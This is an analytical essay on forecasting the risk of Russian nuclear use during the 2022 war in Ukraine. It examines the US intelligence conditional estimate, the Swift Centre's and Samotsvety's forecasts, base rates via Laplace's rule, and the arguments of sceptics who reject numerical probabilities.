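The 50 per cent estimate reached the public in March 2024, well over a year after the danger had eased. *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (Sanger, 2024), which drew on 18 months of interviews for The New York Times with US and other NATO officials, reported that in October 2022 American intelligence was overhearing frequent conversations about nuclear weapons within the Russian military. Some of this was just chatter, but some involved the units that would have to move or deploy the weapons, and one very senior commander was discussing the logistics of detonating one on the battlefield. The CIA soon warned that the likelihood of nuclear use might rise to 50 per cent or higher, but only if Ukrainian forces destroyed Russia's defensive lines and looked as if they might go on to retake Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014.

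The journalist Bob Woodward gave a different condition in his book *War*, published that October. According to the Associated Press's *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, Woodward dated the assessment to late September 2022 and made the 50 per cent conditional on Ukrainian forces surrounding 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. He wrote that the estimate had risen from 5 per cent to 10 and then to 50.

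Other accounts match one version or the other, or fall in between. Sciutto, in *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, reported for CNN that officials saw the loss of whole Russian units around Kherson as a "potential trigger". An investigation by The New York Times (2025) reported that US intelligence had overheard General Sergei Surovikin, the Russian commander in Ukraine, talking about using tactical nuclear weapons to stop the Ukrainians from crossing the Dnipro and heading for Crimea. In that account the condition was a collapse of the Russian lines in the south. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, confirmed the number on the record in The Dartmouth's *Jake Sullivan thinks a lot about what we could’ve done differently* (2025), recalling that intelligence officials told the president a "catastrophic collapse of Russian lines" would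 mean a "50-50 chance" of nuclear use. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, cites Woodward's book but gives a condition closer to Sanger's, and puts the number at "up to" 50 per cent.

The difference matters because Woodward's condition was much closer to coming true. The Russian troops at Kherson were on the west bank of the Dnipro and their bridges were damaged, so Ukraine might have trapped them within weeks. To threaten Crimea, Ukraine would have had to get an army across a very wide river and break through on the other side. A 50 per cent chance of nuclear use if Kherson's garrison was surrounded therefore implied a higher overall risk of nuclear use that October than a 50 per cent chance if Crimea was threatened.

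Some retellings omit the condition. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in 2024 that Washington had seen a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use. TASS was quoting excerpts published by CNN, and Woodward had left the condition out of the sentence it quoted. Harvard's Belfer Center also omitted it when summarising Kühn's *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (2026), giving the likelihood only as "fifty percent or higher".

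The assessment doesn't appear to be public, so all these versions depend on what officials told reporters. ODNI (2024) declassified a related memo from late 2022 about how Russian nuclear use would affect the world economy. It covers grain prices and debt crises in some detail, but the released text gives no probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon.

### How 50 per cent can fit an overall risk of 10 per cent

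A conditional probability is the chance of an event supposing that some other event has happened. The chance of nuclear use given a Russian collapse, written P(use | collapse), is the chance that both happen divided by the chance of a collapse. To get the overall chance of nuclear use, a forecaster has to consider the case without a collapse as well:

P(use) = P(collapse) × P(use | collapse) + P(no collapse) × P(use | no collapse)

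None of the accounts reports what chance the US agencies gave to a collapse. Suppose an analyst put it at 15 per cent, and the chance of nuclear use at 50 per cent if the lines collapsed and 3 per cent if they held. Her overall estimate of the chance of nuclear use would be 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.03, or about 10 per cent. Reporting that estimate as 50 per cent would exaggerate it fivefold.

This may be why other senior officials sounded less alarmed than the 50 per cent estimate would suggest. *China dissuaded Putin from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine* (Petrenko, 2025) reports that Antony Blinken, the secretary of state in 2022, told the Financial Times that "even if the probability went from 5 to 15 per cent", nothing was more serious. His "even if" leaves it unclear whether these were actual estimates. In the example above, the overall chance rises from 5 to 15 per cent if the chance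 of a collapse rises from about 4 to 26 per cent and the 50 per cent stays the same. William Burns, who ran the CIA at the time, gave no number in his September 2024 remarks. CNBC's *CIA director saw ‘genuine risk' of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that there had been "a genuine risk", but that his agency had never thought the West should be "unnecessarily intimidated".

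The formula also changes how to read the rise from 5 to 10 to 50 per cent. In the 2025 account in The New York Times, the agencies' earlier 5 to 10 per cent was the overall chance of nuclear use in Ukraine, while the 50 per cent applied only if the southern lines collapsed. If that is right, the 10 and 50 per cent figures are estimates of different things. An analyst who gave 10 per cent overall and thought a collapse 25 per cent likely could already have put the chance of nuclear use after a collapse at 40 per cent. She would then have raised that estimate from 40 to 50 per cent because of the intercepted conversations, a much smaller change than from 10 to 50.

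### The Swift Centre's conditional forecasts

The Swift Centre's panel made conditional forecasts in the same weeks. UnHerd published them in pairs, alongside the panel's 9 per cent for the whole period to 30 April 2023. Each pair gave the probability that Ukraine would retake a certain place before 1 April and the probability of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe in the 30 days after that.

| Ukrainian gain | Chance of the gain | Chance of nuclear use in the next 30 days |
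|---|---|---|
| Sievierodonetsk, a city just behind the eastern front | 71% | 3.3% |
| Melitopol, a southern city | 48% | 5.1% |
| Chaplynka, a town on the edge of Crimea | 44% | 5.5% |
| Mariupol, deep behind Russian lines | 21% | 1.6% |
| All of Kherson and Zaporizhia provinces | 31% | 3.2% |
| All of Donetsk and Luhansk provinces | 18% | 1.2% |

The panel put the ordinary 30-day risk at 1.3 per cent, so it thought that losing Chaplynka would make nuclear use about four times as likely. Chaplynka is the nearest match to Sanger's condition, because Ukraine could hardly have got there without breaking the southern front and threatening Crimea. The loss of Kherson and Zaporizhia provinces is the nearest match to a collapse in the south. The US estimate of 50 per cent was also higher than the ordinary risk, but it is nine times the panel's forecast for Chaplynka and almost sixteen times its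 forecast for the two provinces.

The panel could not have adopted the American estimate without changing its other forecasts. It considered the fall of Chaplynka 44 per cent likely, so a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use after that event would have implied an overall chance of at least 22 per cent, well above the panel's forecast of 9 per cent.

### Possible reasons for the tenfold gap

Part of the gap may be explained by the time limit, since the panel's forecasts cover only 30 days and the accounts of the US estimate mention no deadline. If the risk after Chaplynka fell stayed at 5.5 per cent a month, it would add up to 16 per cent over three months, and the US estimate would be about three times as high rather than nine. But the risk would take a year to reach 50 per cent, and Sanger wrote that Biden was worried about the next few weeks.

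The difference in timing probably matters more. The panel was considering the weeks after a defeat, while the CIA was considering the defeat as it happened. A nuclear strike might stop a rout, but it is less useful once the territory is lost. Several of the panel's forecasters thought Russia would use a nuclear weapon before losing that much territory or not at all. One wrote that the loss of Kherson and Zaporizhia would come "well after the point" at which using one made sense.

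A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is an even chance that Putin is willing to use a nuclear weapon to stop a rout, and that if he is willing, he has a 90 per cent chance of doing so before the front is lost. The chance of nuclear use during a rout is then 45 per cent. Now suppose the front is lost and he hasn't used one. Either he was unwilling, which had a 50 per cent chance, or he was willing and held back, which had a 5 per cent chance. So the chance that he is willing has dropped to 5 in 55, or about 9 per cent, and the chance that he strikes in the following month can't be higher than that. A forecaster could give 45 per cent to something like the CIA's question and less than 9 per cent to the Swift Centre's without contradicting herself. The panel's numbers show some of this pattern. The risk falls to 1.6 per cent after the capture of Mariupol, which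 one forecaster took to mean that the whole Russian line had collapsed.

The overall 9 per cent forecast covered nuclear use before, during or after any defeat. The panel gave Russia a 31 per cent chance of losing both southern provinces. If that could happen only through a rout, then a rout was at least 31 per cent likely. The chance of nuclear use in a rout was therefore at most 29 per cent (9 divided by 31), even if nuclear weapons would be used only in a rout, which is well below the US estimate of 50 per cent.

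But Russia could also lose territory in an orderly retreat, which an encircled force can't make. One official told Sciutto that the destruction of a large Russian force would be "a sort of precursor" to a threat against Russian territory or the Russian state. If the panel thought a rout only 10 per cent likely, a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use in a rout would account for 5 of its 9 percentage points, and the two estimates would be compatible. Nobody asked the panel about a rout separately from a retreat, so we can't tell how much of the gap is a real disagreement.

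If some of the gap is real, the obvious explanation is secret information, since the panel had no access to the intercepts. A probability of 5.5 per cent means odds of about 1 to 17, and 50 per cent means even odds. To explain the whole gap, the secret evidence would have to be about 17 times more likely to turn up if Putin was going to use a nuclear weapon after a collapse than if he wasn't.

Overheard officers are probably not a strong sign. Armies discuss many operations that they never carry out, and Sciutto's source placed the discussions at "lower levels of the Russian system". His sources and Sanger's agreed that the United States saw no nuclear weapons being readied. Some of the reported evidence sounds stronger. Woodward described credible intelligence about conversations inside the Kremlin, which indicated that Putin himself was seriously considering nuclear use. Perkovich heard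 "vague allusions" to signs that Russia was possibly preparing tactical weapons, which is hard to square with what the other officials said. He proposes questions for telling a serious threat from bluster, such as whether the leader made the threat himself and whether weapons moved in secret. He judges that September and October 2022 was the only time in the war when Russia's threats were urgent.

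It is also unclear which intelligence the estimate was based on. The New York Times dated the Surovikin intercept to October and said the 50 per cent estimate followed from it, but Woodward wrote that Sullivan read the assessment "with dread" in late September. If both dates are right, there must have been other evidence or more than one assessment.

Secret information also has limits that its readers can't easily see. American officials had some reason to trust their intercepts, which had helped them predict the invasion correctly. But they told Sciutto they weren't certain they would notice if Russia moved one or a few small weapons into place, so the lack of visible preparations was only partly reassuring. That October, a commentary in The Moscow Times (2022) pointed out that outsiders are unlikely to detect the most important step, the Russian president's decision to use a nuclear weapon.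 Russia may also have wanted to alarm the Americans. In Euromaidan Press' *Former spy boss* (2025), a former Ukrainian intelligence chief alleges that Moscow planted nuclear documents through captured spies. If Russian officers suspected that the Americans were listening, talking about nuclear logistics would have been an easy way to frighten them.

Officials also had incentives to give a high number. An intelligence agency that fails to warn of a nuclear attack is in far more trouble than one that warns of an attack that never comes. Afterwards, a high number helps to defend the Biden administration against the charge that it was too timid about arming Ukraine. Sullivan brought up the "50-50 chance" when The Dartmouth asked whether the administration had given Putin's threats too much credence. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he described the risk in the kind of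 warning he had received as "not overwhelming, but a genuine material risk".

These incentives explain the retelling better than they explain the original number. The agencies gave the president the estimate in secret, before anyone had a record to defend, and officials were if anything playing down the danger in public. The day after Biden's remark about Armageddon, *Biden's 'Armageddon' talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* (Associated Press, 2022) reported officials' explanation that he had wanted to send an unvarnished message. Sanger later found that the remark had come straight from the intercepts and that the White House was much more worried than officials had admitted.

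Officials may also never have meant 50 per cent to be precise. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and the intelligence agencies' scale has a category, "roughly even chance", that an official could easily have turned into 50 per cent when talking to a reporter. According to Sanger, nobody knew how to assess the estimate's accuracy, because decisions about nuclear weapons depended too much on emotion and accident.

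### The warnings that followed

The estimate prompted a diplomatic campaign to make nuclear use less likely. According to Woodward, Biden told Sullivan to contact the Russians and tell them how the United States would respond. On 21 October the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told Shoigu that Washington knew Russia was contemplating nuclear use, and that if it happened the United States would reconsider the limits it had put on its help for Ukraine. An unnamed US official confirmed to Associated Press that the call was a warning against nuclear use, and that leaders across the government had instructions to deliver the same message. Admiral Rob Bauer, then NATO's most senior military officer, later heard that the Americans had threatened to destroy Russia's forces in Ukraine by conventional means. He had not been in the room, but he recounted what he had heard in an interview for Euromaidan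 Press' *US warned Russia it would “be very, very sorry”* (2026).

This makes it unclear whether the 50 per cent was the chance of nuclear use after a collapse if Washington did nothing new, or the chance allowing for whatever Washington was likely to do. If it assumed Washington would do nothing new, and the warnings halved the danger, the right estimate after the calls was 25 per cent, and the original could still have been correct when the agencies gave it. The Swift Centre's forecasters presumably expected the United States to warn Russia and allowed for that, which could account for another part of the gap.

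The estimate could also have affected the chance of a collapse. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Sanger that the more successful the Ukrainians were, the more likely Putin was to threaten to use a bomb or reach for one. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, Blinken acknowledged that fear of escalation was one reason Washington was reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons. Warnings reduce P(use | collapse), while holding back weapons reduces P(collapse). Bauer thought that holding back weapons did serious harm, and that Ukraine might have won if the West had sent different weapons in 2022.

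It is uncertain whether the warnings worked. Some came too late to have prevented a strike over Kherson. Burns met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in mid-November, after the Russians had left the city. Naryshkin swore that Putin did not intend to use a nuclear weapon, but he would have said this whether or not it was true. Blinken said the United States had "reason to believe" that China had told Russia not to do it, but Sanger found it unclear what, if anything, China's president had signalled in private. One of Sciutto's officials believed that pressure from China and India may have had some effect, but added, "I can't demonstrate this positively". In *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, Kühn (2025) reviewed the main theories of why states refrain from nuclear use, including those based on gains and losses and those based on moral norms, and concluded that without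 verifiable evidence, all of them can explain Russia's restraint to some degree.

Ukraine spent the summer attacking the supply lines of the Russian army at Kherson, which made the west bank very hard to hold, and in November the Russians withdrew across the river. The National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026) puts the number who crossed over three nights at 30,000. The Ukrainians had neither surrounded the garrison nor broken through towards Crimea, so neither version of the condition for the 50 per cent estimate was met. The Swift Centre's conditional forecasts also went untested, because by 1 April 2023 Ukraine had made none of the six gains that the panel was asked about.

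## Base rates for an event with almost no history

Outsiders who lacked the American intercepts needed another starting point. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times in August 1945 by the only country that then had them. Scoblic and Mandel (2022) wrote in a CNN commentary that the base rate for nuclear war is zero because nobody has ever fought one, but that the risk is obviously higher than zero.

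### Laplace's rule of succession

The standard way to avoid a base rate of zero is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in s of the past n years, the rule puts its chance next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If it has happened in none of them, the chance is 1/(n + 2).

The rule assumes that the event has some fixed yearly chance, x, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of x between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − x)^n, so each quiet year makes the high values of x less credible. Averaging x over all its possible values, weighted by how well each fits the record, gives

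∫x(1 − x)^n dx ÷ ∫(1 − x)^n dx = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

This amounts to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without.

Nuño Sempere used the rule in a few lines of code that accompanied the March forecast by Samotsvety (2022). He counted from 1953, which he labelled the first year of Russian nuclear weapons. With 69 years and no nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, the chance for the next year was 1/71, or 1.4 per cent, which is about 0.12 per cent a month. He halved the monthly figure, commenting that Laplace "tends to overestimate stuff", and got 0.06 per cent, close to the group's forecast of 0.067 per cent for the month.

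The starting date makes little difference. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, gives 1/75, or 1.3 per cent. The choice of event matters far more. Since 1953 Russia has not used a nuclear weapon against anyone, fought a nuclear exchange with NATO or destroyed London, so the rule gives each of these a chance of 1/71. They can't all be equally likely unless any Russian nuclear use would be certain to end with the destruction of London. Sempere's halving is a rough correction for this sort of problem, but halving has no more basis in the rule than dividing by ten.

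The unit of time can matter too. With no record at all, Laplace's rule gives even odds that the event will happen in the first period, whether that period is a day or a year. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposed a correction, which gives an event that hasn't happened in n years a 1/(n + 1) chance of happening in the next year. After 69 years, the correction barely changes the estimate, from 1/71 to 1/70. But the war in Ukraine was only seven months old at the start of October 2022. A forecaster who applied the original rule to the war alone would have put the chance of nuclear use in the following year at 50 per cent if she counted in years and 62 per cent if she counted in days. Both estimates are far too high, because she would be ignoring everything that happened before February.

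### What to count

A forecaster therefore has to choose a reference class, and the choice largely determines the estimate. The table applies Laplace's rule to several classes that include, or might have included, the situation in autumn 2022. The number of crises is illustrative, and the list of lost wars could be longer.

| Past cases | Cases without nuclear use | Chance in the next case |
|---|---|---|
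| Years since 1953, for Russia | 69 | 1.4% per year |
| Close calls, from one published list | 16 | 5.6% per close call |
| Months of the war in Ukraine, to October 2022 | 7 | 11% per month |
| Grave nuclear crises, supposing there were five | 5 | 14% per crisis |
| Wars that a nuclear power lost (the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan) | 3 | 20% per war |
| Wars in which a nuclear power was losing land it had just annexed | 0 | 50% per war |

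Counting all years gives a long record, but it treats a year of détente as equivalent to 1962. If most of the danger falls in a few bad years, the average over all years understates the risk in a bad one. Counting only crises corrects this, but the record is much shorter and it is debatable what counts as a crisis. The rule gives 20 per cent with three crises and 8 per cent with ten.

Luisa Rodríguez, writing for Rethink Priorities (2019), also arrived at 1.4 per cent a year. She counted one nuclear war, the bombing of Japan, in the 74 years since 1945, whereas Sempere's one event is the imaginary one that Laplace's rule adds. Counting both gives 2/76, or 2.6 per cent. Rodríguez gave her figure little weight, mainly because the United States faced no threat of nuclear retaliation in 1945 and any country considering a strike now has to take that threat into account.

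Close calls look like a way to get more data. They came up in the comments on a review of Samotsvety's March forecast by J. Peter Scoblic, a historian of nuclear strategy at the think tank New America. One reader found yearly risks as low as 0.1 per cent absurd, given how many ways an early-warning system can fail. Boris Yeltsin had once had his nuclear briefcase opened because of a weather rocket, and Putin, after months of hearing himself compared to Hitler, might not have waited as Yeltsin did. Another commenter answered with a calculation. A published list has 16 close calls, none of which led to a detonation, so the next has a chance of 1/18, or 5.6 per cent. Sixteen close calls in 69 years imply a 17/71, or 24 per cent, chance of one in any given year. Multiplying the two gives 1.3 per cent a year. (The comment has 5.8 and 1.4 per cent, which are slightly too high.)

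This is almost exactly what Sempere got without considering close calls at all, and the algebra shows why. With k close calls on the list, the yearly chance is

(k + 1)/71 × 1/(k + 2)

which gets closer to 1/71 as k grows. A longer list makes close calls more frequent and each one less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel. Someone who discovered a hundred more false alarms in the archives would end up with the same 1.4 per cent. The calculation can't settle the dispute between the two commenters, because it assumes that every close call that ended safely is evidence that close calls are safe.

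Rodríguez wrote that the world may have been lucky many times, or that a close call may very rarely become a war. She noticed that in many cases officers found no other sign of an attack and concluded that the alarm was false, which is weak evidence that the checks work. She cites a 2013 study by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler that used near misses to estimate the risk of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Its median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. But most close calls were false alarms or accidents, whereas the main worry in October 2022 was that Putin would order a strike on purpose.

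Wars that a nuclear power was losing seem a much better match. The table's 20 per cent for this class agrees with the top of Bunn's range, but adding four more lost wars would lower it to 11 per cent, so the agreement means little. None of the three wars threatened land that the losing side regarded as its own. If the class includes only wars that did, as the war in Ukraine does, it is empty, and the rule gives 50 per cent purely from its starting assumption. Choosing past cases that more closely resemble the present one leaves fewer of them, which makes the estimate depend more on Laplace's imaginary event.

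### A base rate made of other people's estimates

Another option is to collect existing estimates and adjust them for the war. Rodríguez had three for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. One was the 0.9 per cent a year from the study of near misses. Another came from a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts, whose median of about 5 per cent over 20 years converts to 0.24 per cent a year. The lowest came from Good Judgment's superforecasters, who in 2018 gave a 1 per cent chance that a state would kill someone with a nuclear weapon before 2021, and a 3 per cent chance that someone would die in Russia if that happened. Together these imply a 0.03 per cent chance over the period, or 0.01 per cent a year.

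The plain average of the three estimates is 0.38 per cent a year. Samotsvety preferred the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root, and got 0.13 per cent. The highest estimate, 0.9 per cent, is 90 times the lowest and contributes 0.3 of the 0.38 percentage points in the plain average. Scoblic accepted the point and said it would lower his own estimate a little.

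They also disagreed about which way to adjust. Samotsvety thought 0.38 per cent was too high for the period since the Cold War, because governments had new ways to de-escalate and had learned from close calls. Scoblic would have raised it to 0.65 per cent even before allowing for the invasion. Samotsvety's linked example was the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, and most of the arms control treaties that once made each side predictable to the other had since collapsed. He also doubted that historians' lessons had reached the two men who could order a launch. On these facts Scoblic had the stronger argument, but they don't show how far to move the number. Before accounting for the war in Ukraine, the available starting points ranged from 0.13 per cent a year to Laplace's 1.4 per cent, so a forecaster who thought the war had increased the risk tenfold could have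 arrived at anything from 1.3 to 14 per cent.

### Whether to give a number at all

Some specialists concluded that nobody should try to estimate the probability. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, argued in Newsweek and on Twitter that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so giving a probability is meaningless. The political scientist Janice Stein (2024) later argued similarly in *How impossible is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?* that no estimate of likelihood is valid without enough cases to form a distribution.

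Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and co-wrote the near-miss study, replied that Podvig had refuted only the frequentist approach. A Bayesian starts with a degree of belief and revises it with new evidence, which doesn't require a series of past nuclear wars. Baum is right about the logic, since hardly any of the 2022 forecasters meant their probabilities as frequencies. But his argument shows only that it makes sense to hold a degree of belief about nuclear war, and anyone's could still be inaccurate.

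In their Brookings commentary, Nelson and Montgomery accept Bayesian methods for adjusting one's own opinion, but not for finding "the actual probability" that Putin will use a nuclear weapon. They also write that nobody in the Kremlin is turning a dial that sets such a probability. It is hard to hold both views, because if there is no objective probability, forecasters can't be blamed for failing to find it. The objection would also apply to elections and coups, which some people have forecast measurably better than others.

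Nelson and Montgomery's argument from disagreement is stronger. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. The two men had much the same information, and Nelson and Montgomery see no way to choose between their estimates, and so no way to combine them. Forecasters would answer that you can score people on hundreds of other questions and listen to those who did well, but that works only if skill at ordinary questions carries over to nuclear ones. Nelson and Montgomery doubt that it does, because superforecasters depend on good base rates. They quote the RAND economist Alain Enthoven, who told an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." One of Samotsvety's forecasters admitted in October that the "proven technique" of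 careful base rates was less applicable here.

Scoblic described nuclear war as close to "Knightian uncertainty", a situation, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which the odds are unknown. Samotsvety disagreed, arguing that one can always begin with Laplace's rule. Scoblic answered that Knight had meant the absence of "statistics of past experience", and that nuclear war is nearly a textbook case of this. He also asked whether anyone had tested such methods on real forecasts of rare events, which was a fair question because Laplace's rule produces a number even when there is no evidence to base one on.

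The two sides then disagreed about what probability to assign when you know nothing. Scoblic had suggested that 50 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would reach London, because strategists have argued for decades about whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it starts. His own estimate was 65 per cent. Samotsvety objected that there were at least four possible outcomes: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places such as London. Someone who knew nothing should therefore give each of them 25 per cent. Scoblic replied that the list could also include containment on one battlefield, in one region of Ukraine, or in Ukraine and its neighbours. Each addition would lower the estimated risk to London, even though nobody had learned anything new.

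Scoblic's objection is right, but it also counts against his own even odds, which come from listing only two outcomes, "London" and "not London". It applies to Laplace's rule too, because the rule starts by treating all values of an unknown chance as equally likely. A long record can outweigh a bad starting assumption, which is why the rule works tolerably well for sunrises, but there is no record to show whether a nuclear war would reach London.

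James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment with a background in quantum theory, understands probability. In March 2022, in a remark that Scoblic quotes, he called himself a believer in forecasting but said the probability of nuclear use was so uncertain that "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude". He later explained that we can learn little from 1945, because Japan didn't know what a nuclear weapon was and so couldn't have yielded to a nuclear threat. He compared the task to forecasting modern presidential elections using only the results from before 1804. Even so, someone who can't choose between 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent has ruled out 50 per cent, so Acton would have disagreed with some of the more alarming claims made that autumn.

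### Possibility and decisions

Nelson and Montgomery suggest thinking about possibilities instead. Analysts would accept that nuclear use might happen, trace the paths that could lead to it, and look for ways to close them off. They could still make relative claims, such as that the danger is greater than it was yesterday. Scoblic and Mandel called the realm of possibility "a vast place" when the UN secretary-general said nuclear conflict was back within it.

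People who say the probability can't be estimated generally estimate it anyway. Experts told Fortune (2022) that the odds of nuclear war were impossible to calculate but small as long as the West stayed out of the fighting. Stein writes that the likelihood can't be estimated, but concludes that escalation by miscalculation was not a grave concern in the weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration and that leaders are far more likely to take risks when they fear losses.

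In *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, Podvig (2022) judged that Russia was still several steps from nuclear use and described the steps. Officials would first have to change their rhetoric, since none had suggested that Ukraine could be a target. Troops would then have to take tactical warheads out of storage, where Russia keeps them apart from their missiles and aircraft, and there was a good chance that the West would see this happen. This description is more useful than a figure of 7 per cent to someone wondering what to watch for. It is less useful to someone who has to decide now whether to send Ukraine longer-range missiles, because Podvig doesn't say how likely Russia is to take the steps.

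About a year after his remark, Acton wrote in an essay for Metaculus that he had been wrong about the value of forecasting nuclear use, though he still thought it was difficult. Fear of escalation had shaped American policy throughout the war, so officials must have been making assumptions about its likelihood, and he thought it better to state and debate them. The size of the risk matters as well as whether it is rising, because it is reasonable to supply weapons for a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea if the attempt carries a 0.01 per cent chance of nuclear use, but much less so if the chance is 10 per cent.

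In Acton's example from 1962, the hawks treated the chance that air strikes on Cuba would lead to nuclear war as if it were zero. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, dropped his usual "probability logic" for "possibility logic" and reasoned that the US shouldn't attack if even one bomb might destroy an American city. That reasoning works only when the alternative is safe. Abandoning Ukraine would have nearly eliminated the risk over Crimea, but Acton thought it might also have emboldened Putin to attack a NATO country, which could end in a far worse nuclear war. When every option could lead to disaster, a government has to compare how likely each one is to do so.

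The decision does not require a precise estimate. Suppose an official would support an attack on Crimea only if it added less than 2 per cent to the chance of nuclear use. She needs to know whether the added risk is above or below 2 per cent, and whatever she decides, she acts as if she knew. Whether it is 0.01 or 0.1 per cent makes no difference to her. This is compatible with much of the sceptics' case, and Acton himself is still uncomfortable with nuclear probabilities given to two or three significant figures. He strongly doubts that even Putin knows what he would do if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea, and wants forecasters to publish the range of their uncertainty along with the forecast.

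### The lesson of the missed invasion

Many forecasters had thought a full-scale invasion of Ukraine unlikely, and so had many Russia specialists, who argued that it would do Putin far more harm than good. According to one of Samotsvety's forecasters, a post-mortem found that the superforecasters had erred mainly by relying too heavily on certain base rates and underestimating Putin's willingness to take major risks. This forecaster was "hesitant to make the same mistakes twice" and gave higher estimates in October 2022 to allow for them. Samotsvety says its own team, however, correctly foresaw the invasion and won a large bet on it.

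The correction was sensible, because the main argument that Russia would not use nuclear weapons resembled the argument that it would not invade. Both relied on the claim that Russia would lose more than it gained and the assumption that Putin would see this. But the invasion showed only that he could misjudge the costs of a conventional war. He had sent troops into neighbouring countries before, whereas no leader had used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

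Another of Samotsvety's forecasters cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that forecasts shouldn't go below 5 per cent when a decision depends on one person. Outsiders can't see that person's constraints or most of their incentives, and Putin may have been acting on bad information that outsiders couldn't guess. Three of the team's seven members went below 5 per cent for the coming month, at 4, 2 and 0.1 per cent, but only one did for the coming year.

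The rule as stated has the same defect as Bunn's estimate, which is that it has no time window. Even 5 per cent a year is far too high as a general rate, since it would have given Russia only about a 3 per cent chance of getting from 1953 to 2022 without using a nuclear weapon. The rule makes sense only when there is reason to think the leader is considering the act. There was reason to think so in October 2022, but the forecasters were still trying to work out how seriously Putin was considering it.

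## Multiplying steps and averaging forecasters

In March 2022 some Londoners were wondering whether to leave the city. No base rate could tell them how likely a nuclear attack on London was, so several forecasters split the danger into steps, estimated a probability for each, and multiplied. Such a forecast is an escalation chain. The arithmetic is correct only if each probability supposes that all the earlier steps have happened:

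P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

When a group makes the forecast, someone also has to combine its members' answers into one number, which statisticians call pooling. Either multiplying the steps or pooling the answers can change an estimate of a rare catastrophe more than tenfold.

### Two estimates of the danger in London

Between 6 and 10 March, eight forecasters, five of them from Samotsvety, estimated the chance that a person in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. They gave 0.067 per cent to a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia that killed at least one person. If that happened, they gave 18 per cent to a nuclear weapon hitting central London, 25 per cent to an informed person failing to get out first, and 78 per cent to anyone still there dying. The product is

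0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.000024

or 24 micromorts, a micromort being a one-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is about ten hours of expected life. The team thought the cost and hassle of moving outweighed this, and did not recommend leaving.

Scoblic (2022), in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, gave an estimate about 15 times higher on 26 March. He began with the chance of conventional war, because he was 95 per cent sure that conventional fighting would come before any nuclear exchange, and because NATO and Russia at least have a long history of approaching conventional war and avoiding it. He estimated a 5 per cent chance of a war within a year that killed at least 100 troops, and a 25 per cent chance that such a war would turn nuclear. The 25 per cent figure combined his own judgement with those of other nuclear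 experts, who disagreed widely. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.25 per cent a year, or about 0.10 per cent a month.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| An informed person has failed to get out | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A person still in London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
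| Death within a month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts | About 15 |

By Samotsvety's accounting, a Londoner facing 370 micromorts would lose almost a week of expected life for every month in the city. Yet Scoblic, who lived a few blocks from the White House, wasn't leaving home and said he would happily attend a conference in London. He expected American and Russian troops to shoot at each other before the danger rose sharply. His monthly figure spread the risk evenly over the year, which he acknowledged was unrealistic, so the separate steps were more useful than their product for someone deciding when to leave.

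### Where the two chains differ

The specialist and the generalists nearly agreed on the chance of a nuclear exchange. The remaining difference between their forecasts is tenfold, and the largest part of it comes from their disagreement over how likely the fighting was to reach London.

Scoblic pointed out that Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers", many of which are in capitals. He thought Britain would probably answer a strike on London by hitting Moscow, and that more or larger weapons would then fall on London. He also quoted General John Hyten, who ran US Strategic Command, saying in 2018 that its annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. That is weak evidence, because an exercise for rehearsing nuclear war will usually include one.

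Samotsvety's forecasters argued that attacking Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons, would invite heavier retaliation than attacking most other European countries, and that leaders could stop at each step. Scoblic replied that neither side wants its weapons destroyed on the ground, so each has a reason to launch first, even though both would prefer peace. Both arguments are reasonable grounds for a higher or lower estimate, but neither yields a specific probability. Clay Graubard, whom Samotsvety asked to check its March forecast, put the probability of nuclear fighting spreading from Ukraine to NATO at 55 per cent, with a range from 10 to 90.

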